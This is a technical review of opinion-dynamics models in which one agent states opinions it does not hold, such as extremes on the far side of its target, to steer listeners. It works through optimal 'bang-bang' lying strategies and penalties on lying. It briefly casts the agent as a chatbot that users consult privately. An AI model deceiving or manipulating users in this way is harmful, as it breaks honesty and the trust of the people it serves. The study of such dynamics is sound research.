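# Strategic misreporting by a persuasive agent in models of opinion change

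## The question and the standard model of an audience

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they hear the opinions of others. Sociologists, physicists, engineers and computer scientists have worked on it since the 1950s, mostly to find out when a group agrees and when it splits into camps. Strategic misreporting is a recent addition to the field. In these models, one member of the group holds a fixed opinion, wants everybody else to adopt it, and may state opinions it does not hold to persuade them.

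A housing cooperative of fifty members has to set next year's service charge. Positions range from -1, the deepest cut anybody proposes, to 1, the steepest rise, with 0 meaning no change. One member wants no change and talks to the other forty-nine one at a time. An honest member would tell each of them 0. But if people move a tenth of the way toward whatever they hear, somebody at 0.6 who hears 0 moves to 0.54, while somebody at 0.6 who hears -1 moves to 0.44, which is closer to what the speaker wants. So the speaker has a reason to argue for drastic cuts with members who favour a rise, and for a steep rise with members who favour a cut. The speaker could also be a chatbot that all forty-nine consult in private.

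Glendinning, Gomes and Wolfram (2025), in *What is the optimal way to lie?*, treat this case in the most detail and call the speaker "the liar". A more neutral name is "the misreporting agent". The other members are listeners, who state their own opinions truthfully and update them based on what they hear. The target, x_d, is the opinion the agent wants them all to reach.

To determine whether misreporting works, a modeller has to specify who hears whom, how far people's opinions move in response, whether the agent makes one public statement or can tell each listener something different, and what the agent wants, including how much it minds misreporting. Modellers had standard assumptions about the audience long before anyone added a misreporting agent.

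### Averaging and bounded confidence

The simplest answer is repeated averaging. The psychologist John French sketched it in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it a general form in 1974. In each round, person i replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everybody's:

x_i(t+1) = a_i1 x_1(t) + a_i2 x_2(t) + … + a_iN x_N(t)

The weight a_ij is how much i trusts j. The weights stay fixed, none is negative, and each person's weights sum to 1. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, state that the group approaches a single opinion from every starting point if and only if, after enough rounds, any two members both draw on some common third member. A group in which everybody gives everybody some weight meets this condition after one round.

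Fixed weights leave out the fact that people may take less notice of a view the further it lies from their own. The Hegselmann-Krause model therefore lets influence depend on the opinions themselves. In the continuous-time form that Glendinning and colleagues use, it reads

dx_i/dt = (1/N) Σ_j P(x_i, x_j)(x_j − x_i)

The left side is the speed at which person i's opinion changes. Each other person j pulls i toward x_j with a force proportional to the gap between their opinions, scaled by the interaction function P, a number from 0 to 1. P may depend only on the listener. With P = 1 − x_i², for example, people near either extreme hardly move. P may instead depend on the gap. Under bounded confidence, P is 1 when the two opinions are closer together than a radius R and 0 otherwise, so people ignore opinions farther than R from their own. According to the survey *Continuous Opinion Dynamics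 under Bounded Confidence* (2007), Krause and Hegselmann arrived at this rule in 2000, as did Deffuant and colleagues independently, in a model where people meet in pairs.

An example with five people shows the effect of the radius R. Persons A to E start with opinions of -0.8, -0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.1. The equation advances by one time step of 0.1, so each new opinion is the old one plus 0.1 times its speed. With R = 2, everybody hears everybody, and each person moves a tenth of the way to the group average. With R = 0.35, D at 0.6 hears only C, who is 0.2 below, and E, who is 0.3 above. D's speed is (−0.2 + 0.3)/5 = 0.02, so D ends the step at 0.602.

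| Person | Start | One step, R = 2 | One step, R = 0.35 | Long run, R = 2 | Long run, R = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.8 | -0.71 | -0.796 | 0.1 | -0.7 |
| B | -0.6 | -0.53 | -0.604 | 0.1 | -0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.404 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.602 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.894 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

The large radius produces consensus, in which all opinions converge to one value, while the small radius produces two clusters. Person C moves toward the middle when A and B are within the radius and away from the middle when they are outside it.

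The steps with the small radius are tiny because the equation divides by all N people, including those the listener ignores. Hegselmann and Krause's original rule works in rounds and divides only by the number of people within the radius, so each person moves straight to the average opinion of those they hear. Under that rule, A and B meet at -0.7 in one round, and the other three meet at about 0.63 in two. Comparing speeds between papers therefore requires checking which version each paper uses.

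Hegselmann and Krause also ran their rule on 625 random opinions between 0 and 1. With a radius of 0.01, 38 separate opinions remained. With 0.15 the population split into two camps, and with 0.25 it reached agreement. (On a scale from -1 to 1 those radii double.) In their explanation of the two camps, the most extreme people are influenced only from one side, so they move inward and form clusters. The clusters then attract people from the thinly populated areas around them, including the centre, until a gap wider than the radius opens. This gap never closes, and it can open even in a population that starts as an unbroken chain, with each opinion within the radius of the next. Such a chain guarantees agreement among up to four people, but not among five or more.

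### Listeners with an anchor

Hegselmann and Krause quote the psychologist Robert Abelson, who noticed in 1964 that nearly all such models end in universal agreement and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get lasting division. Bounded confidence is one possible assumption. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, made another. In their model, the circumstances that gave a person their first opinion go on acting while the group talks. A cooperative member on a small pension wants a lower charge, and still has the small pension after every conversation. In Hegselmann and Krause's notation,

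x_i(t+1) = g_i x_i(0) + (1 − g_i)[a_i1 x_1(t) + … + a_iN x_N(t)]

Person i's initial opinion x_i(0) is their anchor, and g_i, between 0 and 1, is the weight they keep on it. If every g_i is 0, the model reduces to DeGroot's.

Suppose two people start at -0.6 and 0.6, and each gives half the weight to their own anchor and half to the other's latest opinion. After one round, both are at 0. In the next round, each averages 0 with their own anchor, which moves them to -0.3 and 0.3. The swings shrink until the pair settles at -0.2 and 0.2, a third of the original gap. If both people could rest at a common opinion c, the rule would give c = g_i x_i(0) + (1 − g_i)c for each of them. For any positive g_i, this implies c = x_i(0), so both anchors would have to equal c. Hegselmann and Krause state the same result for groups of any size. Given enough influence between members, the final pattern is a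 consensus only if everyone with a positive anchor weight agreed at the start.

Anyone who wants to steer such a group therefore faces a limit, however skilled they are. Talk can bring the listeners closer to a target, but their anchors remain after it stops.

### The honest agent that never moves

If one agent in the audience states its true opinion to everybody and never changes it, that agent wins in many models without misreporting.

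Under DeGroot averaging, the agent puts all its weight on itself, so if its influence reaches everybody, directly or through others, the group can only settle on the agent's opinion. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2020), in *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics*, proved that even when each person's opinion is a random yes-or-no variable, all opinions converge in probability to that of the stubborn agent. The group also converges to the agent's opinion in the Hegselmann-Krause model, provided P is positive. The highest opinion in the group can only fall and the lowest can only rise, so the range shrinks to a single point, which must be the opinion of the one member who never changes. Glendinning and colleagues note that in their own simulations with P = 1 − x², the population reaches x_d even when the agent can only tell the truth.

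The honest agent brings listeners to its target, but slowly. In the cooperative, with N = 50, target 0 and P = 1, each listener's distance from the listeners' average shrinks by a tenth in every step of 0.1, so disagreement among the listeners halves in about seven steps. Their average m takes close to 350 steps to halve, because the agent is one voice in fifty and so dm/dt = −m/50. If the listeners lean toward a rise and average 0.4, they agree with one another almost at once and then drift toward 0 very slowly. A simulation in which a misreporting agent brings everybody to the target therefore does not by itself show that misreporting had any effect. Showing an effect requires a comparison with an honest agent in the same population over the same time.

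Under bounded confidence, an honest agent may persuade nobody. If an honest agent at 0 joins the five people in the table and R = 0.35, the nearest listener, at 0.4, is too far away to hear the agent, and C then drifts further away. In this case, misreporting could let the agent influence people it otherwise couldn't, not just persuade them faster.

Adding more honest advocates does not always win over more listeners, either. In *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, Hegselmann (2014) added between one and fifty "radicals", whose opinions stayed fixed at 0.9, to fifty ordinary listeners spread between 0 and 1. A single charismatic leader whose opinion is counted several times is mathematically equivalent to a group of radicals. For some confidence radii, more radicals won over fewer listeners. For others, a few radicals converted nobody, a larger number converted everybody,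 and a still larger number converted fewer. A run with five radicals suggests why. The listeners near the radicals moved over to them, and in the fourth period the chain of intermediaries that had carried the radicals' influence to everyone else broke. Hegselmann made only one run for each combination of confidence radius and number of radicals, using evenly spaced starting opinions, and warned that random starts might behave differently. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little weight, but the mechanism is plausible.

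An honest agent can move anchored listeners only part of the way towards its own opinion. Friedkin and Johnsen showed that when one of two people never moves, the other shifts by a constant share of the initial gap. If the agent stays at 0, a listener who starts at 0.8 and gives half the weight to that initial opinion ends at 0.4, however long they talk. *Consensus as a Nash Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game* (2017) contains a similar result for a game between a fixed leader and followers. Stubborn followers settle between their own initial opinion and the leader's, while the others adopt the leader's opinion. Hegselmann and Krause reproduce a four-person example from Friedkin and Johnsen's later work, in which the third person never moves and opinions that start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 end at 60, 60, 75 and 75.

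### Other ways to steer a population

Misreporting is one of several mechanisms mathematicians have used to model the deliberate steering of opinions. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) compares it with three others. The mechanisms differ mainly in how much power the modeller gives the person doing the steering.

The bluntest way to model influence is to push opinions directly, by adding a term u_i to each person's equation to represent advertising or media pressure. This assumes an outsider who can move anybody, regardless of what that person thinks of the source. Estrada and colleagues prove that, for any continuous interaction function, such a push can bring a population from any starting opinions to any target opinions. The result reflects the strength of that assumption more than it explains persuasion.

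Other modellers let the outsider push only a few leaders, whom the followers then follow. In Albi, Pareschi and Zanella (2014), in *Boltzmann type control of opinion consensus through leaders*, the leaders balance closeness to the target against closeness to the followers' average opinion, since a leader too far ahead loses influence. The model requires followers who give leaders a separate hearing, and each leader shows the same opinion to all of them. (A warning for anyone who codes this model: Glendinning and colleagues, when they summarise it, print the leaders' pull as the leader's opinion minus the target. Albi and colleagues have the leader's opinion minus the follower's, which is what draws followers toward leaders.)

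A controller can also leave every opinion alone and rewire the network, as a platform does when it changes whose posts people see. Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram (2024), in *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks*, assume a controller who sees every opinion and can strengthen or weaken every connection, but only at a limited speed. People still hear only each other's real opinions, so the target must lie between the lowest and highest opinion at every moment. If all opinions end up on one side of the target, no rewiring can bring them back to it. Nugent and colleagues show that for any target strictly between -1 and 1, there are starting positions from which the controller fails.

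The misreporting agent has none of these powers. It is a member of the population, one of fifty in the cooperative, and it influences others through the same interaction function as everyone else. *Generalized Opinion Dynamics from Local Optimization Rules* (Chatterjee, Sarwate and Vishwanath, 2014) describes a similar agent, an outside influencer who inserts a fake person into the group in each round. The misreporting agent instead chooses what opinion to state to each listener, anywhere between -1 and 1. Because these statements need not match any real opinion, they can move a listener's opinion further than the truth would.

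## Adding an agent that misreports and finding its best report

Glendinning and colleagues change the Hegselmann-Krause equation in one place. Person 1 is the misreporting agent, whose own opinion stays at the target:

dx_1/dt = 0, with x_1(0) = x_d

Each listener i, from 2 to N, follows

dx_i/dt = (1/N) [ P(x_i, y_i)(y_i − x_i) + Σ_{j≥2} P(x_i, x_j)(x_j − x_i) ]

The report y_i is the opinion, from -1 to 1, that the agent states to listener i. It replaces the agent's true opinion x_d, which the ordinary model would use, and it can change at any moment. Listeners take the report at face value. They do not compare the reports they receive, or distrust the agent because of its earlier reports. A report to one listener can still affect the others indirectly, because a listener whose opinion has changed influences them from the new position.

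The idea of an agent that states opinions purely for their effect is about ten years older. In *Optimal Opinion Control*, Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2015) let one "strategic agent" state any opinion to everybody at once, once per round. Their agent is a campaigner that tries to get as many voters as possible into a given range of opinions by a given date. The agent of Glendinning and colleagues speaks to each listener separately and tries to bring them all to one opinion as soon as possible.

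### What the agent minimises

The agent chooses its reports to make this cost as small as possible:

C = ∫ from 0 to T of [ (1/N) Σ_i ½(x_i − x_d)² + ν Ψ(x, y) ] dt

The squared distances measure how far the population is from the target. The cost adds them up from time 0 to T, so it is lower for an agent that gets everybody to the target early than for one that gets them there late. Ψ is a penalty on misreporting, and the penalty weight ν sets how much it counts relative to the distances. The rest of this section sets ν to 0, so the agent misreports without penalty.

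Finding the best reports is a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics for choosing a whole course of action when each action changes the situation for the next. Estrada and colleagues give the example of aerospace engineers, who plan a trajectory that uses little fuel and still ends in a safe landing. In the cooperative, the agent makes 200 reports to each of 49 listeners over 20 time units, in steps of 0.1, so a full plan consists of 9,800 numbers. They have to be chosen together because what the agent tells one member now affects what that member later tells the other 48.

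Glendinning and colleagues avoid most of this work by planning one step at a time. They adapt the method from Albi, Herty and Pareschi (2014), in *Kinetic description of optimal control problems and applications to opinion consensus*. It runs as follows:

1. Take the listeners' current opinions as given.
2. Hold each report constant for the next time step.
3. For each listener, find the report that minimises the cost over that step alone.
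4. If that report lies outside the range from -1 to 1, replace it with the nearer end of the range.
5. Move all opinions forward by one step and start again.

Within a single step, the report to one listener affects only that listener, so choosing the 49 reports means solving 49 separate problems with one unknown each. Glendinning and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting strategy is usually not optimal. They use it because it gives formulas simple enough to extend to very large populations.

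### Overstating, then telling the truth

Suppose P depends only on the listener, as it does when P = 1 or P = 1 − x². Write S_i for the sum of the gaps between listener i and the other listeners, Σ_{j≥2} (x_j − x_i). One step of length Δt then takes the listener to

x_i(new) = x_i + (Δt/N) P(x_i) [ (y_i − x_i) + S_i ]

With no penalty, the agent can do no better than to land the listener exactly on the target. Setting x_i(new) equal to x_d and solving for the report gives

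ỹ_i = x_i − S_i − N(x_i − x_d) / (Δt P(x_i))

In the cooperative, N/Δt is 500. If all 49 listeners are at 0.5, P = 1 and the target is 0, then S_i is 0 and the ideal report is 0.5 − 250 = −249.5. Reports cannot go below −1, the deepest cut anyone has in mind, so the agent reports −1. This is the best report allowed, because the squared distance is a parabola in y_i with its lowest point at −249.5 and therefore decreases all the way from y_i = 1 to y_i = −1.

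The size of P affects how fast a listener moves but not, in this example, which end of the scale works best. That would change if P also depended on the report. A listener with bounded confidence might ignore a report of -1, and the agent would then have to report an opinion closer to the listener's own.

The ideal report falls inside the permitted range only when a listener is very close to the target. If everybody holds the same opinion x, the ideal report is −499x, which lies between -1 and 1 only if x is within about 0.002 of 0. So the agent tells each listener the most extreme opinion on the far side of the target until that listener has almost reached it, and then tells the truth. Control engineers call a strategy that jumps between extremes "bang-bang".

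Glendinning and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated 50 people with P = 1 − x². The agent reported an opinion of −1 to listeners above the target and 1 to listeners below it, then abruptly switched to reporting its true opinion. The whole population reached the target quickly and in finite time. They compare this with the Northern Ireland peace process, in which both sides exaggerated early progress to encourage compromise and later gave a more modest account. The comparison is loose because exaggerating progress differs from overstating one's own position, and because each side in Northern Ireland faced another that was also exaggerating.

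A few reports in the simulation fit neither phase. One of them, at around time 2, was neither an extreme nor the truth. Such reports appear when a listener is about to cross the target. Suppose, with P = 1, that a member of the cooperative is at -0.02 and the other 48 listeners average 0.2. In the next step those 48 will pull the member up by 0.021, to just above 0. One-step control picks a report of -0.58, which cancels the overshoot exactly. But the others are still at about 0.2, and in the following step they pull the member up by another 0.019. The agent can offset at most about 0.002 of that, so the member stays at the target for only one step. An agent that planned two steps ahead would report -1 immediately and leave the member slightly closer to the target after the second step.

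Intermediate reports can also have causes other than short planning. Glendinning and colleagues point out that if half the listeners are just above the target and half just below it, the reports that move them exactly to the target lie inside the range. With the cooperative's numbers and listeners at 0.001 and -0.001, the agent would report about -0.45 to the upper half and about 0.45 to the lower half.

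### How much time misreporting saves

In the simplest comparison with an honest agent, all 49 listeners start at 0.5, the target is 0, and P = 1. The listeners agree with one another, so only the agent moves them, and they all move together.

As before, an honest agent halves the distance in about 34.7 time units, and the listeners' opinion at time t is 0.5·e^(−t/50). The stepwise formula of Glendinning and colleagues gives 34.6 for a step of 0.1. The pull weakens as the listeners get closer, so they never quite reach the target. They come within 0.05 of it after about 115 time units and within 0.01 after about 196.

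If the agent reports -1, dx/dt = (−1 − x)/50 and the opinion is 1.5·e^(−t/50) − 1. The opinion falls to 0.25 after about 9.1 time units (50·ln 1.2) and reaches 0 after about 20.3 (50·ln 1.5). In steps of 0.1, the agent reports -1 for 202 steps, reports about -0.53 once to bring the opinion to 0, and tells the truth from then on. Over the first 20 time units, the cost is 0.75 for the misreporting agent and 1.69 for the honest one.

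Both agents are taking the listeners to the same place. In this population misreporting changes the speed and not the destination.

Speed can still decide the outcome if there is a deadline. If the cooperative votes at time 20, the honest agent's listeners will be at 0.34, still in favour of a rise, and the misreporting agent's will be at 0.005. The model's time unit has no fixed length in days, because its length depends on how often people talk and how far one conversation moves them.

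The advantage also depends on where the listeners start. An honest agent always needs 34.7 time units to halve their distance from its target. An agent that reports -1 needs 14.4 if the listeners start at 1 and only 2.3 if they start at 0.1, because the pull of its report hardly weakens near the target, while the pull of the truth fades to zero. The agent also needs to be able to report a position well beyond its target. If the target is -0.9, a report of -1 barely overstates it, and listeners at 0.5 take 31.4 time units to cover half the distance. If the target is -1 or 1, the agent can't report anything more extreme. Glendinning and colleagues note that it then does best to tell the truth, because any other report would slow the listeners down.

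All these times are proportional to N, because the agent's voice has a weight of 1/N.

| Population N | Honest agent, time to halve the distance | Agent reporting -1, time to halve it | Agent reporting -1, time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 34.7 | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| 500 | 347 | 91 | 203 |
| 5,000 | 3,466 | 912 | 2,027 |

Hegselmann and colleagues derive a bound for DeGroot averaging that grows in the same way. If each of 49 voters gives the agent a weight of 1/50 and the agent states the same opinion in every round, about 148 rounds are enough to bring every voter within 0.05 of that opinion. With 499 voters and a weight of 1/500, about 1,500 rounds are enough.

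Misreporting makes the agent 3.8 times as fast at halving the distance in every row of the table, but a single agent is still slow to move a large population. An agent that reports -1 to 5,000 people is far slower than an honest one that talks to 50. Whether the weight 1/N is realistic therefore matters more than whether the agent lies. That weight suits a member of an assembly who gets the same hearing as everyone else, but is less suited to a chatbot that thousands of people consult, since each user may give it the same attention however many others there are. If every listener gives the agent a tenth of their attention, the times in the row for N = 10 apply to a population of any size.

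### Choices that change the result

In Glendinning and colleagues' model, the agent reports privately, knows everyone's opinion exactly and plans one step ahead. A modeller can change each of these assumptions, and a poor choice usually shows in the output.

When P = 1, an agent that must give everyone the same report can respond only to the average opinion. Suppose 24 members of the cooperative are at 0.5, 24 are at -0.5 and one is at 0. The average is already on target, so the best public report is the truth. If the agent could report privately, it would tell the upper group -1 and the lower group 1. This makes little difference while the members also talk to one another, because they are converging anyway. Each group moves 0.050 towards the target in the first step if the agent is honest and 0.052 if it misreports privately. If the members hear only the agent, at the same weight of 1/50,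 private misreporting cuts the time needed to halve their distance to the target from 34.7 to 9.1. A model that allows private reports when the speaker has only a public platform will therefore exaggerate the speaker's power most when the audience is divided and its members are isolated from one another. A sign of this error is that the agent reports -1 to some members and 1 to others at the same moment.

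*Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models people connected through several networks at once, such as one at work and one among friends. They care about the final consensus and can state different opinions on different networks, but they incur a penalty that rises with the square of the misstatement. Every member may misreport, so the outcome depends on how the misreports combine. Glendinning and colleagues leave for future work a version of their own model with several misreporting agents, each limited to one public statement at a time.

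The agent is assumed to know opinions perfectly, but for most of the run it uses very little of this knowledge. Clipping turns ideal reports of -249.5 and -50 into the same -1, so the agent mainly needs to know which side of the target a listener is on, and even that knowledge can be unreliable. If the target is 0, suppose the agent guesses the side correctly with probability p and reports -1 when it guesses "above" and 1 when it guesses "below". For a listener above the target, the average report is 1 − 2p. When p is more than one half, this average is below 0 and so pulls harder than the truth would.

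Knowing when to stop is harder. If the agent keeps reporting -1 to the listeners who started at 0.5, they pass the target at time 20.3, reach -0.5 at about time 55 and continue towards -1. An agent with only a rough idea of its listeners' opinions can overshoot like this, or alternate between reporting -1 and 1 while their opinions hover around the target. If a simulated population settles exactly on the target, the modeller has probably given the agent more precise information than any real speaker would have.

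The agent also needs to know how listeners influence one another. Glendinning and colleagues tested a version in which 500 people meet in random pairs instead of influencing one another simultaneously, and the agent ignores the influence of a listener's peers. At time 100, the listeners' average opinion was further from the target than in the full model. Because the test made both changes at once, it does not isolate the effect of ignoring peer influence.

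How far ahead the agent should plan depends on the audience. With P = 1, planning only a short way ahead works almost as well as planning further. If 39 members start at 0.6 and ten at -0.4, an agent using one-step control reports 1 to the ten members for the first six steps. This is a mistake in the long run, because the members soon agree among themselves and their average, which starts at about 0.4, has to come down. But it delays their arrival by only about 0.2 time units out of nearly 17.

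With bounded confidence, an agent that plans only a few rounds ahead can win far fewer voters than one that plans the whole campaign. Hegselmann and colleagues spread eleven voters evenly from 0 to 1, gave each a confidence radius of 0.15, and had the agent try to get as many as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 within ten rounds. The agent won six voters when it planned three rounds ahead and eight when it planned four or five. The best ten-round plan won all eleven. Under DeGroot averaging with equal weights, the same software took only seconds to find a plan that won all eleven voters, whatever the length of the campaign.

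Glendinning and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. Longer plans take much more computing because each additional step adds another full set of reports to the search, and this version had only ten listeners. If one-step control fails to bring every listener to the target, a modeller should still repeat the run with a longer plan, even if only for a small population. If more listeners then reach the target, the short plan caused at least part of the failure, and the first run is not evidence that the audience can resist a misreporting agent.

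## Choosing a penalty on misreporting

An agent that faces no penalty for misreporting states -1 or 1 to almost everybody until they reach its target. Few real speakers behave like that, because lying takes effort, troubles them or risks discovery. In the model, the penalty term νΨ(x, y) represents all these deterrents. Glendinning and colleagues try five versions of Ψ.

Four of the five penalties lead to a best report with the same structure, a baseline plus a push toward the far side of the target. The baseline is what the agent would say if it cared only about the penalty. The push grows with the listener's distance from the target and shrinks as ν rises. The four penalties differ mainly in the baseline: the truth, the average of the agent's current reports, its previous report, or the opinion an ordinary listener in its place would have moved to. The remaining penalty uses absolute values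 instead of squares and produces a different kind of strategy.

### Distance from the true opinion

The most common choice makes the agent pay for the square of each misstatement:

Ψ = (1/N) Σ_{i≥2} ½(y_i − x_d)²

Estrada and colleagues use the same penalty in their review, without dividing the sums by N. They leave the division out of both parts of the cost, so the best reports stay the same.

Glendinning and colleagues interpret the penalty as the psychological cost of lying and cite *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012). In that experiment, 42 students answered yes-or-no questions about what they had done that day, and the colour of the answer labels indicated whether to lie or answer truthfully. At the start, lies took the three groups of students an average of 148 to 222 milliseconds longer than true answers and produced four to five percentage points more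 errors. One group then practised by lying on three-quarters of the trials, and its delay fell to 53 milliseconds. Another lied on a quarter of the trials, and its delay rose to 239 milliseconds. When all the groups went back to lying half the time, the difference between them remained only for the questions they had practised on.

This supports some penalty on lying, but not the particular formula. A yes-or-no answer is either true or false, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger lie is harder to tell, let alone whether the difficulty rises with the square of the lie's size. The agent in the cooperative also tells each member the same lie about 200 times, and repetition of this kind made lying easier for the students, an effect that a constant ν leaves out. How much practice helps is still in dispute. According to *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, no study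 has found people lying faster than they tell the truth, while *When deception becomes easy* describes newer theories in which lying is sometimes no harder than honesty.

A modeller must also choose what to measure the distance from. *Lies are crafted to the audience* contrasts two accounts of lying. In one, people weigh self-interest against their own morals, so what matters is how big the lie seems to them. In the other, they design lies that their audience will find plausible. The experiment separated the two by giving speakers beliefs that differed from those they attributed to their listeners, and the paper's title suggests that the second account fits better. If so, it might be better to penalise the distance between the report and the listener's opinion. The penalty for a report of -1 would then be larger with a listener at 0.9 than with one at 0.1, whereas the standard penalty is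 the same for both.

The standard penalty does have a convenient solution. Suppose that P = 1, the target is 0 and all listeners hold the same opinion x. For each listener, the agent minimises ½x_new² + ½νy², where x_new is the listener's opinion after the step. Raising the report by a small amount raises x_new by Δt/N times that amount, so at the best report (Δt/N)·x_new + νy = 0, or

y = −(Δt/(νN)) x_new

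The listener moves according to x_new = x + (Δt/N)(y − x). Substituting the report into this gives

x_new = x · (1 − Δt/N) / (1 + Δt²/(νN²))

Each step therefore multiplies the distance to the target by the same factor, and the time needed to halve it is

t* = Δt · ln 2 / [ln(1 + Δt²/(νN²)) − ln(1 − Δt/N)]

As ν grows without limit, the first logarithm goes to zero and t* approaches the honest agent's half-life. For any finite ν, t* is shorter, so some misreporting always benefits the agent. For the cooperative, with N = 50 and a step of 0.1, the formula gives the following.

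| Penalty weight ν | Report to a listener at 0.5 | Half-life from the formula | Actual time from 0.5 to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (honest agent) | 0 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 0.01 | -0.10 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| 0.002 | -0.50 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 0.001 | -0.99 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.00022 | -4.5, cut to -1 | 3.5 | 9.1 |

The bottom row contains a trap. Glendinning and colleagues turn the formula around to find how small ν must be to shorten the half-life by a factor k:

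ν ≤ (Δt²/N²) / [(1 − Δt/N)^(1−k) − 1]

A tenfold gain in the cooperative requires a ν of about 0.00022 and means exerting ten times the honest agent's pull. On a listener at 0.5 the honest pull is 0.5, so the agent would have to state an opinion 5 below the listener's, at -4.5, which is beyond the limit of -1. The derivation of the half-life ignores this limit, as Glendinning and colleagues state, and the limit matters most when the listeners start far from the target. At ν = 0.00022 the agent reports -1 until the listeners are within about 0.11 of the target, and the tenfold gain applies only after that. Halving their initial distance therefore takes 9.1 time units, the same as with no penalty. For listeners who start at 0.5, the half-life formula is safe to use down to a ν of about 0.001.

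The same ν can also represent a strict penalty or a mild one, depending on the time step. For small steps, misreporting speeds up the approach by a factor of about 1 + Δt/(νN). At ν = 0.002, that factor is 2 with a step of 0.1 but only 1.1 with a step of 0.01, and the half-life rises from 17.3 to 31.5 although nothing about the agent or the listeners has changed. This happens because, under one-step control, the agent counts the benefit of a report only over the next step, and a report moves the listener less in a shorter step. A modeller who shortens the time step for accuracy will therefore unintentionally make the agent more honest, unless ν shrinks in proportion. The models of very large populations include this rescaling.

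Short planning also makes a given penalty look stronger than it is. At ν = 0.01, an agent that weighed all the future benefits of a report would report −(√(1 + 1/ν) − 1)·x, or about −9x. It would report -1 to listeners at 0.5 and keep doing so until they were at about 0.11. The agent using one-step control at the same ν reports -0.10. Limiting the far-sighted agent to the same modest gain in speed would require a ν of about 2.3, more than 200 times as large. So if a small penalty keeps a simulated agent nearly honest, the reason may only be that the agent is short-sighted.

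Glendinning and colleagues simulated this penalty with 50 people and P = 1 − x². At ν = 0.000001, the agent behaved almost as it does without a penalty. At 0.01, its reports stayed much closer to the truth. The population reached the target in both cases, as it would with an honest agent that never moves. Under bounded confidence, however, the population may not reach the target, because a large enough ν can leave distant listeners out of the agent's reach.

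### Different reports to different people

A speaker who tells members on one side to expect cuts and members on the other to expect a rise is in trouble if they compare notes. Psychologists call this the multiple-audience problem. Glendinning and colleagues represent it by penalising the difference between every pair of reports:

Ψ = (1/(2N²)) Σ_{i≥2} Σ_{j≥2} ½(y_i − y_j)²

Economists have studied the same difficulty as a matter of credibility. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons ask whether a politician should meet conservative and liberal constituents separately or together, and what changes when a firm's claims about its profits affect both its bond rating and its wage negotiations. "Cheap talk" means claims that carry no direct penalty. The firm wants lenders to think its profits are high and the union to think they are low, but a single public statement cannot do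 both. Farrell and Gibbons show that a second audience can make a speaker's claims to the first either more or less credible.

People tailor their statements when they can. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, had participants describe a person to two audiences, one that liked the person and one that did not. The participants shaded each description toward its audience's attitude. Their later memory of the person's behaviour also shifted toward the view of the audience with which they had come to share an understanding. Neither finding fits the model well, because the misreporting agent shades its reports away from the listener's opinion, past the target, and its own opinion never moves.

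This penalty's baseline is the average of all the agent's reports. As ν grows, the reports to different listeners become more alike, but they need not be true. If all 49 members of the cooperative start at 0.5, then for any ν the agent reports -1 to each of them, incurs no penalty and halves their distance from the target in 9.1 time units. The penalty only matters when listeners are on different sides of the target or at different distances from it.

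The simulations again used P = 1 − x². With ν = 0.00001, the agent reported −1 to some listeners and 1 to others, as before. With ν = 0.001, it first reported −1 to everyone, because more of the population started above the target than below it, and then switched abruptly to reporting the truth.

That uniformity is probably due in large part to the method, which cuts reports to the permitted range only after solving for the best ones. When P depends only on the listener, this is exact for the distance penalty, since the agent can choose each report separately. Here the penalty makes each best report depend on the others, so cutting them one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose P = 1 and ν = 0.001, with 30 members of the cooperative at 0.5 and 19 at -0.5. Without limits, the best reports are about -57 to the upper group and -55 to the lower one, which would put the average exactly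 on the target in one step. Cutting them to the permitted range makes both -1, so the agent looks perfectly consistent. But a direct search for the best reports between -1 and 1 gives -1 for the upper group and about 0.46 for the lower one. ν has to be 0.1 to bring the two reports within about 0.015 of each other. With this penalty, the minimisation should include the limits from the start.

### Reports that change quickly over time

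The jump from -1 to the truth is a weakness of the strategies so far. A member who has argued for the deepest possible cut for months and then comes out for no change will surprise the people who were listening. Glendinning and colleagues point to research in which such reversals lower trust in a leader or look opportunistic, and they penalise the speed at which each report changes:

Ψ = (1/N) Σ_{i≥2} ½[(y_i(n) − y_i(n−1))/Δt]²

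Here n numbers the time steps. The baseline is the agent's previous report. When P = 1, the best new one is

y_i(n) = y_i(n−1) − (Δt³/(νN)) (x_i(n+1) − x_d)

before any cut to the permitted range. As long as a listener is above the target, the report keeps falling, and it starts to rise only when the listener has passed the target. The agent therefore brakes too late, and opinions can swing back and forth.

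To see when they do, take listeners who all agree, set the target to 0 and ignore the limits on reports. Write a for Δt/N and b for Δt³/(νN). Eliminating the reports leaves one equation that links the listeners' opinion at three successive steps:

(1 + ab) x(n+1) − (2 − a) x(n) + (1 − a) x(n−1) = 0

Its solutions are built from powers λⁿ, where λ solves (1 + ab)λ² − (2 − a)λ + (1 − a) = 0. They oscillate when λ is a complex number, which happens when (2 − a)² is less than 4(1 + ab)(1 − a). Most of the terms cancel, leaving a < 4b(1 − a), or

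ν < 4Δt²(1 − Δt/N)

In the cooperative, the threshold is about 0.04. It does not depend on the listeners' initial opinions and hardly depends on how many listeners there are, but it falls to about 0.0004 if the time step is 0.01.

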